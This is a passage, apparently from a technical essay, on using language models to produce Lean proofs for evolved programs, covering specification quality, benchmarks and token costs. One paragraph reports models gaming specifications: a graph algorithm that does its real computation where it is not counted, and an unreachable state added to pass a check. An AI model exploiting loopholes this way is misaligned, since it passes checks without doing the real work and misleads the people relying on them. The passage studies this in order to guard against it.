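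Most benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists only two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and Verina, in which the model writes the specification and the result is compared with a reference. *P³* (2026) points out that several others also supply the code and leave only the proof to the model, so success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

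Specifications that people or tools supply can be poor too. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) took new baseline measurements in Lean on three groups of tasks from a large benchmark and excluded six other groups because of their specifications.

As a safeguard, experts review each VeriContest specification, and the designers also test it on correct answers and on deliberately altered ones that it must reject. In the sorting task, an altered answer for the list 3, 1, 2 could be 0, 0, 0. The weak specification would accept it, and the designers would notice the error. Engineers could test a steel-mill controller's specification the same way, using a recorded run in which the controller stalls.

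Models also find loopholes in specifications that people wrote. Lehre's rules count only submissions, not the computation between them. For a hard graph problem, a model designed an algorithm that learns the whole graph through submissions, solves the problem with uncounted computation, and submits the answer. The proof is valid, but the algorithm could take exponentially long to run. An early version of the pipeline required each algorithm to have a state in which it does something other than guess at random. A model could satisfy this by adding a state that the algorithm never reaches.

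For a scheduler or cache, the specification would be a few short properties, such as "never pick a machine without room". People can read these in minutes, however long the proof is, but they still have to notice which properties are missing.

### Larger programs and the cost of each proof

For single functions with a clear specification, language models have already made proofs much easier to produce. The evidence for larger programs is less favourable. *Vero* (2026) tests models on 43 multi-module Lean projects derived from real software. The best system fully solved 27, and 10 were not fully solved by any system. *Vero* attributes the failures to difficulty organising a whole project rather than proving individual steps. This is a problem for evolved programs of several hundred lines, because the best way to keep them checkable is to divide them into functions with contracts, and someone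 has to choose those contracts.

The number of tokens needed also limits how often a search can request such proofs. In Lehre's completed runs, one pass through the pipeline used between 144,000 and 1.1 million output tokens, where he recorded the number, and produced between 1,086 and 2,901 lines of Lean proofs and definitions. Some runs used more in total because they repeated the pipeline, up to five times. By comparison, Vulcan's entire search for the single-region spot-machine scheduler used about 200,000 output tokens. Lehre's proofs concern average running time, and proving a simple limit on a single decision should take far less work. But even at 144,000 tokens each, proofs for 10,000 candidates would take 1.4 billion tokens.

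Engineers could save money by proving properties only for the winning program, but the docking experiment suggests that a search without checks may end with a winner nobody can certify. As a compromise, they could run cheap checks on every candidate, such as Anvil's grammar and a short Z3 query, and attempt language-model proofs only for a few finalists. If those proofs fail, the search can continue from the best program that has been proved.
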